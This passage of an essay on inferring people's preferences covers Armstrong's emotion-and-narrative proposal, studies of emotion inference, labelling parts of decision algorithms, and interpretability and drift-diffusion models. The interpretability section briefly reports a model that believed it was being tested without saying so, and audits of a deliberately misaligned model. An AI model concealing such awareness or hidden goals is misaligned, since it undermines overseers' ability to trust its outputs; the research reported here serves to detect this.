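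This is a preference for simplicity, but it differs from the preference for short programs, which failed to separate the planner from the reward function. A program for "avoids shame" would be very long because it would have to recognise shame in thousands of settings. Armstrong's scheme counts avoiding shame as one item because people already have a word and a story for it. The scheme is therefore somewhat like a programming language whose designer has chosen the basic vocabulary, and the normative assumption lies in that choice.

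The broadcast version also shows how easily one can infer too much from an emotional reading. Suppose the diner takes fruit only when his boss is at the table. His concern for his reputation may be genuine, and a helper should respect it. But it shows what he wants his boss to see, and he may still prefer to eat cake.

### Emotions first, answers second

Armstrong turns this theory into a sequence of training steps. Developers would first choose the main emotions and narratives they care about, and train a system to recognise them in people. It would only need to do this better than chance, as people do. The system would then read a large collection of people's statements about their values and about one another's statements, and ask questions. People would give feedback on its conclusions, often in terms of the original emotions and narratives.

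Procedure P, by contrast, lets the machine find its own categories and has people label which statements are reliable. Under the new order, the system would judge which statements are reliable from the emotions and stories it had learned to recognise. If the diner says "I'm happy with fruit", for example, it could consider whether he looks pleased and whether being a healthy eater is part of the story he tells about himself.

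Armstrong expects people to find the simplification this order produces more acceptable, because the categories already indicate what they consider important. He also thinks this order is less likely to go badly wrong, and might find unconscious preferences that people would endorse if they knew about them. He offers no experiment to support these hunches. Psychologists have, however, studied whether people infer what someone wants from their emotions and whether emotions are visible enough to support the inference, both of which the proposal relies on.

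### Inferring wants from a reaction

Someone who smiles at an outcome probably wanted it, and someone who looks surprised probably didn't expect it. The review *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* describes this as reverse appraisal and gives it a formula:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) · P(b, d),

where b stands for the person's beliefs, d for their desires, e for the emotion and o for the outcome.

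Suppose the canteen runs out of cake and the diner smiles when he gets fruit. The observer starts with even odds on whether he wanted cake or fruit. If 60 per cent of people smile when they get what they wanted and 20 per cent smile when they don't, his smile makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of fruit. The normative assumption is in those two percentages, because nobody could measure them without already knowing who had got what they wanted.

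People do reason in roughly this way. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) told participants about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and believes he was either on that plane or on another, safe flight. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw a picture of Grace's face, and then rated how plausible each of the four combinations of desire and belief was.

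When 52 people saw only Grace's reaction to the news, they correctly inferred her desire in all eight versions of the story, but both her desire and her belief in only two. Another 57 people also saw her expression while she was still expecting the outcome, and they ranked the right combination of belief and desire first in every version. For example, if she looked happy beforehand and upset afterwards, they could tell that the news had contradicted her belief. Children can do some of this by about the age of five. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) tested 122 children and found that when a character's expression stayed equally positive or negative, the children correctly inferred her desires but not consistently her beliefs.

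Wu and colleagues then added an action to Grace's story. She finds white powder in a chemical factory and puts some in John's coffee, believing in some versions that it is sugar and in others that it is poison. In half of the versions, her action makes no sense given what she wants and believes. In one of these, she wants John to live, thinks the powder is poison, puts it in his coffee anyway, and looks pleased and surprised when he survives. Participants who saw only this last reaction correctly inferred that she wanted him to live. But they also concluded that she had thought the powder was sugar, which made her action sensible and left her surprise unexplained.

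A model that combined the plausibility of Grace's actions with that of her expressions matched people's judgements closely, with correlations of 0.95 or more in every experiment. Without the expressions, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. So people treat emotions as evidence about desires, but they also assume that the person acts sensibly. Wu and colleagues warn that this assumption could mislead observers in cases of coercion, addiction or compulsion. If the impulsive diner winces while taking the cake, for example, an observer who reasons like these participants might decide that he mistook it for something healthier. The participants could not have blamed an impulse, because they were asked only about desires and beliefs.

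The experiments also do not show that the inferences are right about real people. The researchers invented Grace's desires and chose faces to match, assuming that people look pleased when they get what they want. Participants who recovered the invented desires applied the same assumption in reverse. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that research on faces often confuses three questions: which expressions people produce, how accurately others read the emotions behind them, and how others respond to an expression whatever the person feels. Researchers can use posed pictures to answer the third question, which is roughly what Wu and colleagues measured.

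Observers also reason from wants to emotions. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a television game in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Someone who wanted only money would never do worse by stealing, yet contestants split about half the time.

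Observers inferred several motives from a single choice. They thought a player who split cared less about money, more about not taking an unfair share, and more about being seen that way. A computer model that made similar inferences could reproduce people's predictions of 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief. A version that included only the desire for money could not, because concern for fairness or reputation affected the predictions for nearly every emotion.

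Houlihan and colleagues aimed to describe how people reason about emotions, and did not test whether the predictions were correct. But their approach suggests how emotions besides regret could help distinguish between compatible pairs, because people who make the same choice for different reasons should feel differently about the result.

### How much a face reveals

The faces in such experiments are clearer than those in a canteen. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence that people show six common emotions through characteristic expressions, such as a scowl for anger. It cites a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 22 per cent of the episodes in which people felt the emotion, and the correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion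 was 0.31.

How strongly an expression indicates an emotion also depends on how often it appears without that emotion. If people scowl in 22 per cent of angry episodes and 11 per cent of others, a scowl doubles the odds that someone is angry. But if they scowl just as often when they aren't angry, perhaps because they also scowl when concentrating, a scowl is no evidence of anger. Barrett and colleagues note that most studies do not report how often an expression appears without its emotion.

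Two studies of judo fighters show how this could mislead an observer. The researchers looked for Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks and wrinkle the corners of the eyes. Many people take these smiles as a sign of real happiness, but only 8 of 55 winners showed them in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Interaction with an audience predicted the smiles better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were. An observer relying on these smiles would have found no sign that most of the winners had wanted to win. An audience may give people more to care about, as in Armstrong's broadcast, but it can also change which feelings they show.

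Other research is more encouraging. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* describes an experiment in which tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated expressions and reported what their own faces conveyed. The study used a neural network to identify 28 distinct dimensions of expression, whose meanings were 63 per cent preserved across the countries. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of expression that distinguish what people feel. Tests that use only six stock expressions may therefore be too crude. But the first study measured what deliberate imitations mean to people, not how often their faces show what they feel.

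Context also helps. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Their expressions were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise, and observers read the faces differently when they knew the scenario. Someone watching the diner would know the scenario, and would mostly need to tell whether he was pleased or disappointed, which is easier than telling shame from guilt. A single smile over the melon is still weak evidence. Many reactions to different dishes, some of them in private, would be stronger evidence, provided the errors were not all in the same direction.

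### Stories that shape the choice

Personal narratives could provide some of the evidence that facial expressions don't. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, argue that people make decisions partly through stories when they can't list the possible outcomes or assign probabilities to them. For example, a couple considering divorce first looks for a story that explains their fights, such as a clash of basic values or a stressful year. They then use that story to imagine a future together, and the dread or hope they feel moves them to leave or stay. People usually imagine one future for each option instead of weighing many.

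If this is right, two couples could want the same thing, such as a peaceful home, but one might divorce and the other stay together because they believe different stories. An observer who inferred their preferences only from these choices might conclude that the couple who divorced valued independence more. Hearing their stories would correct this, because a story contains beliefs about the situation as well as feelings about what might happen. It is therefore evidence about both the planner and the reward function.

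But the stories can be as arbitrary as the prices in the anchoring experiment. Johnson and colleagues discuss studies by Pennington and Hastie in which people gave verdicts on realistic trial evidence. Participants overwhelmingly defended their verdicts with stories about what the people involved had intended and done, and the stories differed greatly depending on the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the order of the evidence, making it harder to build a coherent story, verdicts shifted dramatically. The order of the evidence helped determine the stories, though most people would say it should matter no more than a social security number.

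People also pick up stories from one another, and Johnson and colleagues argue that catchy, memorable ones spread. When the diner says he ate the cake because he has no willpower, he may be right, or he may be repeating what people usually say about cake.

### Choosing the categories

Armstrong admits his proposal is vague, and that someone else could reach a different verdict by using another narrative. A buyer who pays less after a private insult can say he was standing up for himself, while his friends say he was sulking. Both stories involve familiar emotions, so we can't use the rule that broad emotions count for more than quirks to choose between them.

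The categories differ between cultures and periods. Armstrong mentions honour, which once covered many more situations than it does now. A man who fought a duel over an insult could once explain it by a value his neighbours shared, but today they might call it a compulsion. Barrett and colleagues give the examples of *gigil*, an irresistible urge to pinch or squeeze something cute, and *liget*, a form of exuberant collective aggression, neither of which has an English name. The meanings of facial expressions also vary. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably read the wide-eyed, gasping face that many psychologists associate with fear as a sign of threat. A system trained on one group's categories could therefore misread another group's values.

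Measuring the body would not provide a neutral standard for identifying emotions. Barrett and colleagues found no physical measure, alone or in combination, that reliably identifies a particular emotion. For example, skin conductance, a measure of sweating, may rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry. Researchers who look for bodily signs of anger must first decide who is angry, usually by asking the participants or observers, or by judging for themselves. The emotion labels therefore also depend on human judgement, as Armstrong accepts.

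His order of training also gives the people who choose the categories considerable influence over what the system later asks and infers. If the developers include guilt, the system might ask the diner whether he feels guilty about the cake. If they include comfort, it might ask whether cake helps him relax after work. He could honestly say yes to both, but the first answer would suggest hiding the cake and the second would suggest serving it.

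## Looking inside the decision algorithm

The diner can honestly say both that cake makes him feel guilty and that it helps him relax. If his friends could see how he decides, they might find that only one of these feelings affects what he takes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers what a person does in every situation, but not how the person decides. It treats two algorithms as the same if they give the same output for every input, a principle called algorithmic equivalence. Armstrong later proposed dropping this principle. An observer who can inspect the algorithm, whether as computer code, a diagram or a brain scan, might find that two agents that behave identically want different things.

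### Two reasons to call a bet

Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice can call, matching Bob's bet so that they compare cards, or fold and give up the hand. Bob has been playing confidently, but only one pair of cards would let him win. Alice calls. She may want to win the money, or she may be fond of Bob and want to lose to please him.

An observer might find either of two short programs in her head. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards. She can see two cards in her hand and five on the table, so Bob could hold any of 990 pairs. If one of those pairs beats her, her chance against a random hand is 989/990, or about 0.999. The second ignores the cards and estimates her chance from Bob's manner. Suppose Bob seems confident, and this program estimates her chance at 0.2.

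| Line of the program | Alice who wants the money | Alice who wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the input | Her cards and the table | Bob's behaviour |
| 2. Estimate the chance of winning | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| 3. Compare the estimate with 0.5 | Call if it is higher | Call if it is lower |
| 4. Otherwise | Fold | Fold |
| Result | Calls, expecting to win | Calls, expecting to lose |

Armstrong combines the two estimates in one program, which computes

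P = a·h₁(cards) + (1 − a)·h₂(Bob's behaviour),

where h₁ is the estimate from the cards, h₂ is the estimate from Bob's behaviour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The program then compares P with 0.5, as before. An Alice who wants to win calls if P is higher, and an Alice who wants to lose calls if it is lower.

| | Trusts the cards (a = 1, P = 0.999) | Trusts Bob's manner (a = 0, P = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
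| Wants to win | Calls | Folds |
| Wants to lose | Folds | Calls |

Each action appears under both goals, and the same is true for weights between the extremes. With a = 0.8, P is 0.84 and an Alice who wants to win calls. With a = 0.2, P is 0.36 and an Alice who wants to lose also calls. An observer can't tell the two Alices apart from the call alone, but can by reading the program, because the direction of the comparison shows the goal and the weight shows the belief.

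Watching Alice in other situations would normally show whether she wants Bob or money. Her friends could see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* accepts this, but says it works because of the assumptions people already make about how others behave. Without those assumptions, Alice could want Bob and still act in every situation like someone who wants money.

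For example, suppose the first program instead computes 1 − h₁ and calls when the result is below 0.5. This Alice calls in exactly the same hands as one who calls when h₁ is above 0.5. The number 1 − h₁ could be her estimate of her chance of losing, in which case she wants to win and judges her cards well, or of her chance of winning, in which case she wants to lose and judges them badly. The code is the same either way, so an observer can't learn what she wants by reading it without knowing what the number stands for.

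Armstrong raises this problem about h₂. The card estimate is hard to misread, because it rises whenever Alice's hand improves relative to a random one. But h₂ is only a number that varies with Bob's manner. If Alice thinks Bob is a skilful bluffer, a low h₂ could mean that she expects him to have poor cards, and the Alice who calls on a low h₂ would then be calling to win.

The observer could learn more by watching h₂ change. If h₂ is an estimate of Alice's chances, its value for a given manner should fall after Bob turns out to have had strong cards and rise after he turns out to have had weak ones. It would also be easier to accept as an estimate if it rose when Alice's own cards were better.

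### Where the random number enters

Armstrong applies the same approach to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts the price people offer for a product. In his toy model, a buyer who has just heard a random number n between 0 and 99 offers

price = ¾·V(X) + ¼·n

for an object X. V(X) is the average of three modules. One tracks how much the buyer needs the object, one tracks how they feel on seeing it, and one compares it with similar objects. If the modules value a bottle of wine at $12, $30 and $18, V is $20. The buyer then offers $20 after hearing the number 20 and $35 after hearing 80.

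The formula doesn't determine where the number enters. Suppose each module's output shrinks to three quarters of its original value, and ¾·n is then added to one of the outputs. The three outputs still average ¾·V + ¼·n, whichever module receives the number. After the buyer hears 80, for example, the outputs add up to 9 + 22.5 + 13.5 + 60 = 105, and a third of that is $35. Even an observer who knew every price the buyer would ever offer could not tell which module had received the extra 60.

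Armstrong compares four wirings. In two of them, the number enters the module for need or the one for similar objects, and he concludes that anchoring is a bias, because a random number has no bearing on how much someone needs a bottle of wine or on what similar bottles are worth. In another, the number enters the emotion module, which he takes as weak evidence that anchoring is not a bias. Something a person has just heard can affect their feelings, as a scream would, and if people really enjoyed naming prices close to numbers they had heard, one would expect the number to enter here. He considers the fourth wiring uninformative.

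This applies Armstrong's comparison of insults and random numbers to the buyer's internal processes. The observer no longer has to guess whether the buyer's feelings were involved, but still needs a normative assumption that an irrelevant influence on a module belongs to the planner, while an influence on the emotions may belong to the reward function. Emotions aren't always a reliable guide to preferences, however. A shopper in a bad mood because of traffic may offer less for the wine, but few people would say that the traffic made the shopper value it less.

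The verdicts also depend on the names of the modules. Swapping the names of the emotion module and the module for similar objects would change the verdict from bias to preference without changing any connections. Armstrong answers that the names must be based on what the modules do at other times. If a module always retrieves memories of similar objects, that supports calling it the module for similar objects, whatever happens when the buyer hears a number.

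### When people model themselves

In the four wirings, an outsider decides which influences are errors. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* lets the buyer decide by giving her a model of her own future choices. Her model leaves out the random number, so she predicts that she will offer V(X), which is $20, for the wine. This prediction is wrong, because she will offer $35 if she hears 80. But the essay argues that an observer could justifiably treat her self-model as the correct account of her values and the extra $15 as a bias.

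If a person's self-model leaves something out, that is fairly weak evidence that it is a bias, because people can be unaware of real preferences. A man may believe that he doesn't care what his colleagues think of him, yet choose his clothes with them in mind. He may want their approval even though his self-model leaves it out.

The essay's second version is more convincing. The buyer only sometimes knows that the number affects her. Whenever she knows, she prevents her future self from seeing it, and otherwise she leaves things as they are. She is then opposing the effect in herself, which is a good reason to count it as a bias.

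The diner does something similar when he asks the canteen each morning to leave cake off the menu, though he might just enjoy making the request. Someone who could see his algorithm could check whether he asks because he predicts that he would otherwise eat the cake. If he still asked on days when he expected to choose fruit anyway, it would be more likely that he enjoys asking.

*Beyond algorithmic equivalence* then defines a person's reward function as the one they model themselves as having. A reader objected that people change their minds about which of their drives are biases. A philosopher who takes heroin might go back and forth on whether it satisfies his real preferences, even though the experience of taking it stays the same, and he might never know when he had finished thinking. The reader suggested using the view he would reach after thinking for a long time, but added that his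 view might never settle. Armstrong replied that whether a drive is a bias or a value is indeterminate in principle, though observers can make good judgements in practice.

### Three levels of knowledge

These examples all give the observer a diagram whose parts are already labelled. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent to show how much the labels add. Black-box knowledge covers only the agent's behaviour. White-box knowledge also covers its algorithm, so the observer can follow every step, but the parts have no meaningful labels. Structured white-box knowledge adds correct labels for what each part does, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

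People have a mixture of the first and third kinds of knowledge about one another. When they watch someone freeze on a stage, they can infer from their understanding of other minds that the person is probably afraid. They have little of the second kind, since they know almost nothing about the nerve cells involved.

Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, since one can always add a calculation that has no effect on the output. Knowing a system's inputs and outputs (black-box knowledge) therefore isn't enough to identify its internal algorithm (the white box). But engineers who reverse-engineer systems have good ways of choosing between candidate algorithms. They can start from a restricted class of models, keep whichever model works for their purpose, or prefer the simplest. Armstrong considers simplicity very effective for making this choice.

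Simplicity fails at the next step, which is labelling the parts of the algorithm. Suppose the diner's algorithm has two modules that take in what he sees and feed a third, which picks a dish. The natural labels are "beliefs" and "preferences" for the first two and "action selector" for the third. But a diagram of the algorithm would have the same shape if "beliefs" and "preferences" were swapped.

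The observer can also move the boundaries between the modules. In one labelling, the beliefs and preferences modules only pass information along, and the action selector contains everything else. This labelling is simpler than the natural one because the observer doesn't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins. It is almost the same as the degenerate pair whose planner ignores its reward. The other two degenerate pairs correspond to labellings in which the preferences module contains nearly the whole algorithm and the action selector does almost nothing.

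### What a module keeps track of

Armstrong's remedy is to add requirements for applying the labels, which he calls structural assumptions. A very weak one is that beliefs and preferences both receive observations and both influence the action selector. This excludes labels that don't fit the diagram, but not the swap or the shrunken modules. A more useful one is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs.

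When the canteen runs out of cake, the diner's beliefs about what is on the counter should change at once, while his liking for cake should stay roughly the same. If the observer has swapped the labels for beliefs and preferences, the module labelled "preferences" will change every time the diner looks at the counter. The same test rules out a preferences module that only passes its input along, because its contents change with every observation.

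But changing slowly isn't enough to mark something as a preference. A reward of 0 for everything never changes, so the planner that ignores its reward passes the test. Some preferences also change quickly, as the diner's appetite does during dinner, and some beliefs last a lifetime. Armstrong therefore wants concepts so rich that only something clearly a preference could fit them. He would add assumptions about which situations change people's preferences and which behaviour shows a bias. Other assumptions could be that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger. People would have to supply these judgements, since more observation leads only to white-box knowledge.

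Learning can provide further evidence, as it did for the poker estimate. But even a module that learns badly may deserve its name, as Armstrong shows with the word game Codenames, in which one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses which words on the table it refers to. The words left are "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice", and Bob gives the clue "Aquatic" for one word, "Dolphin". Alice has a mental map of how closely Bob associates words, and her program picks the word nearest to the clue on that map. The map wrongly puts "New York" nearest to "Aquatic", perhaps because New York is on the coast, so she picks "New York".

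Alice's map also moves further from Bob's real associations after every round. An observer who saw only this module might do better to call it a reversed map of Bob's associations. Under that reading, Alice is choosing the word she thinks Bob did not mean, so she is trying to lose.

Now suppose the map belongs to a larger part of her mind that becomes active whenever she sees Bob, thinks about what he will do or remembers talking to him. Suppose also that the map clearly works as a map of word associations in other settings. Armstrong thinks we could then say Alice is trying and failing to understand Bob. Her connections to the real Bob justify the label, even though the map's contents are wrong.

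The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols get their meaning. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) treats it as a practical matter of evidence. Suppose we know that an agent's symbol "snark" means fur, but not whether its symbol "gavagai" means rabbit or cooked meal. "Gavagai" probably means rabbit if the agent nearly always expects snark when there is gavagai, and cooked meal is more likely if it almost never does. The relations between symbols can therefore narrow down their meanings, because the agent formed those relations by dealing with the world.

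Some outside information is still necessary. Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, a script that nobody can read, together with a short text in both Linear A and English. The short text contains far less information than the encyclopaedia but makes all of it usable. This works only because someone who knew about the world wrote the encyclopaedia. If it were random text, a key that made sense of it would have to contain nearly all the information itself. The structural assumptions are supposed to work like the short text. If people's minds are organised into something like beliefs and preferences, a few assumptions should be enough to label the remaining parts. Armstrong calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that even many examples would not separate them.

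A label can also predict well without corresponding to anything in the agent. In another of Armstrong's examples, someone feels fear and disgust together only when they are cold. An observer who labels this combination "cold" can use it to predict the temperature correctly, even though the person has no such concept. An observer who found a "preference for cake" in the diner's brain could make the same mistake.

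### Whether looking inside escapes the theorem

Armstrong acknowledges that the theorem also applies to algorithms, because the proof still works when one replaces each planner with all the algorithms that do the same job. An observer who knows the whole algorithm still has to decide which part of it counts as the reward. Armstrong hopes to gain a lighter set of normative assumptions, such as the rule about irrelevant influences on a module.

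A critic made this point in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Armstrong had suggested building up a person's preferences from the judgements they make in passing. The critic replied that behaviour determines these judgements no better than it determines preferences, and that learning how people judge one another's preferences would not help, because behaviour does not determine that method either.

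Armstrong answered with a more specific definition. People often build partial mental models of real or imagined situations and judge some outcomes within them as better or worse. He calls such a model, together with its judgments, a proto-preference, and in a related post he calls the short-lived piece of mental model itself a model fragment. Two people could behave identically and still have different fragments, so an observer who can see the fragments has information that the theorem leaves out. The normative assumption is then that the fragments are evidence of what a person wants.

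The critic found this usefully specific but asked how an observer would know which fragments belong to the person. When a friend imagines how much the diner is looking forward to his cake, the friend's brain contains a model in which cake is marked as good, but that mark describes the diner's preference, not the friend's. An observer would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks that they don't, but that people's attitudes to their own reflexes do.

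The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to read such models from a brain within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience, and described this use of it as close to science fiction. Even so, the critic was more optimistic about this approach than about any other. They disagreed mainly about how much remained to be worked out about what "my" means in "my model", and neither of them had a rule for it.

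Another commenter doubted that any part of an agent contains its preferences. An agent might have quantities a, b, c and d, and its preferences might be some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers calculate. Similarly, a car's fuel consumption depends on the engine, the tyres and the driver, but no part of the car contains it. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way people interpret agents and one another. In his view, f is a labelled model in the onlookers' heads, but it might still be a natural way to describe the agent once it is well defined.

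If the commenter is right, inspecting the diner's brain could give accurate values for a, b, c and d, and the normative assumption would be the choice of f. Inspection would still be useful, because two friends who disagree about whether the diner wants cake could find out whether they disagree about what happens in his brain or about which f to use.

The same commenter noticed that a program could calculate something called "preferences" and immediately delete it, without affecting what the agent does. So an observer who finds a quantity that looks like a preference also has to show that changing it changes what the agent does.

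A reader of the anchoring example objected that such structural differences always show up in behaviour. In the toy model, one could ask the buyer how much they need the wine. If the answer rises with the random number, the number has entered the module for need. Armstrong agreed that the differences are detectable in such clean diagrams, but thought that a few nearly irrelevant connections would make them much harder to detect. He also accepted that, for an ideal observer, complete knowledge of behaviour might be equivalent to looking inside the algorithm, but argued that a real observer should learn more from behaviour and brain data together than from behaviour alone.

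The objection is right that a module that can affect speech or action in some situation will leave evidence in behaviour there. But the buyer's answer about need is also behaviour, so the observer has to assume that it reflects need, just as someone reading the diagram has to assume that the module tracks need. Looking inside may therefore greatly reduce the number of questions the observer has to ask, but it doesn't weaken the assumption.

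### Reading goals in neural networks

Developers have white-box access to their own neural networks, though nobody has it to a person. They can read every connection, record all the activity and rerun the same decision as often as they like. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside these networks, so it is a good test of how far full access leads to correct labels.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand networks completely, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted its main focus to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour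 often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies six diverging research orientations, which trade off completeness, resources required and applicability differently.

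Even the smallest networks can have more than one explanation that looks correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical tasks. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking whether either input is true while the other is false.

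The network was small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation. Many parts of it could reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own, and for each part, several interpretations of the neurons fitted equally well. The researchers also started from two possible algorithms and looked for each in the network. They changed an intermediate step in the algorithm, made the matching change to the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in more than one place in the network.

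This is the labelling problem again, even though the whole network was visible and the tests went beyond observing inputs and outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the same problem explains why interpretability findings often fail to generalise and depend on researchers' choices of method. It also warns against treating the ability to decode a concept from a network's activity as evidence that the network computes that concept. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may only need to predict and control the network, but a helper who has to choose the diner's dinner would need more than that.

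A network for "exclusive or" is also the worst case for Armstrong's remedy. He expects meanings to narrow when an agent's internal structure is rich and closely connected to the world, and this network has few neurons and deals only with true and false. Larger networks may be easier to label. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports on an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire. In an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that this combination, which had seemed arbitrary, occurs because the neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

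By 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi cautions that the old and new figures for language models are not directly comparable, but considers the work an important advance. He also quotes Cammarata's argument that each explanation limits the possible explanations of everything around it, so the work gets easier as more is explained. This is what one would expect in Armstrong's optimistic scenario.

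Labelling neurons is not yet enough to find goals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Hindustan Times that it would be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might also contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals directly in a language model that writes code. They counted something as a goal only if the model commits to it before acting, can carry it out by different means in different settings, and keeps it until the task is done. This is the kind of rich concept Armstrong recommends. They gave the model 253 lists of two to four tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and looked for signs of the next task before the model started it.

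They found these signs in 122 attention heads, components that gather information from earlier in the text. They inserted the heads' output into a separate run of the same model and asked the model what operation it was performing. The answer matched the model's next task about 60 per cent of the time when the output came from the end of the preceding line of code, and more than 90 per cent of the time when it came from the indentation of the new line. Inserting the output from the indentation into a program in another language made the model carry out the same task there in 96 per cent of cases. A second language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones.

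This meets the requirement that a supposed goal must affect what the agent does, but the goal's location is less certain. The model could still do most of its tasks when the 122 heads were the only ones in the upper layers that could read the next instruction. It also performed well when the researchers blocked only those 122 from reading it, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. The model therefore has more than one route from the instruction to the action.

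These goals are also closer to intentions than to preferences. The researchers had written the tasks into the prompt, and could read from the heads which one the model was about to do. The same kind of readout from the diner would show that he was about to take the cake whether he was rational, impulsive or anti-rational. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a language model had to reach a goal square on a grid. The researchers could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. But they already knew where the goal was, and they note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

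Finding an undisclosed goal is harder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators did better with these descriptions than with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data.

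The training rewards descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true. Like the label "cold" in Armstrong's example, a description could work well without matching any concept in the model. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy tools that directly monitor a model's internal activity.

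Such tools may be most useful for finding self-models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identified a small set of internal representations that a model can report, hold in mind and use in its reasoning. Some of them reveal reasoning and reactions that never appear in the model's output. If a model represented one of its own habits as a mistake, these representations would be a natural place to look for evidence of it.

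A more direct test of Armstrong's proposal would need two networks that choose the same dinners, one trained to want cake and the other trained to want fruit but give in to cake. Investigators would have to tell which was which without seeing the training records. The trainers could check the answers against the rewards they had used, but they would first have to show that each network had learned the intended goal.

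## Using psychological models of how people choose

Nobody can rerun a diner's decision and change one neuron at a time, as developers can with a neural network, so psychologists study how people decide less directly. They propose a mechanism, work out which choices and response times it should produce, and compare these with what people do in experiments. An observer who accepts a well-tested mechanism can fit it to the diner's behaviour and infer his preferences from the fitted parameters. This relies on the normative assumption that one of those parameters measures what he wants.

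### The drift-diffusion model

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) calls the drift-diffusion model the dominant account of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience. The model treats a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence. When someone looks at cake and fruit, the evidence starts at 0 and moves at an average rate v, called the drift, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person takes the cake if the evidence reaches an upper bound a first, and the fruit if it reaches −a first. The decision time is the time it takes to reach a bound.

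The drift stands for how much better the person finds cake than fruit, so it comes from the reward function. The bound stands for caution, since a person with a higher bound needs more evidence before acting. The bound and the noise belong to the planner. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av),

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. If v is 0, the mean time is a².

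The first formula is the noisy rationality formula with 2a in place of b, so choices alone still reveal only the product of a and v. The second formula provides the other equation needed to find a and v separately.

Suppose two neighbours each choose cake over fruit on 80 per cent of evenings, but one takes 0.87 seconds on average to decide and the other takes 3.46. For both, 2av = ln 4, so av is about 0.69. If cake counts as 1 and fruit as −1, their average choice is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which equals tanh(av). Dividing the average choice by the average time gives v/a, which is 0.69 for the first neighbour and 0.17 for the second. The observer can then solve for a and v.

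| | Quick neighbour | Slow neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with cake | 80% | 80% |
| Mean decision time | 0.87 seconds | 3.46 seconds |
| Caution (a) | 1 | 2 |
| Strength of preference (v) | 0.69 | 0.35 |

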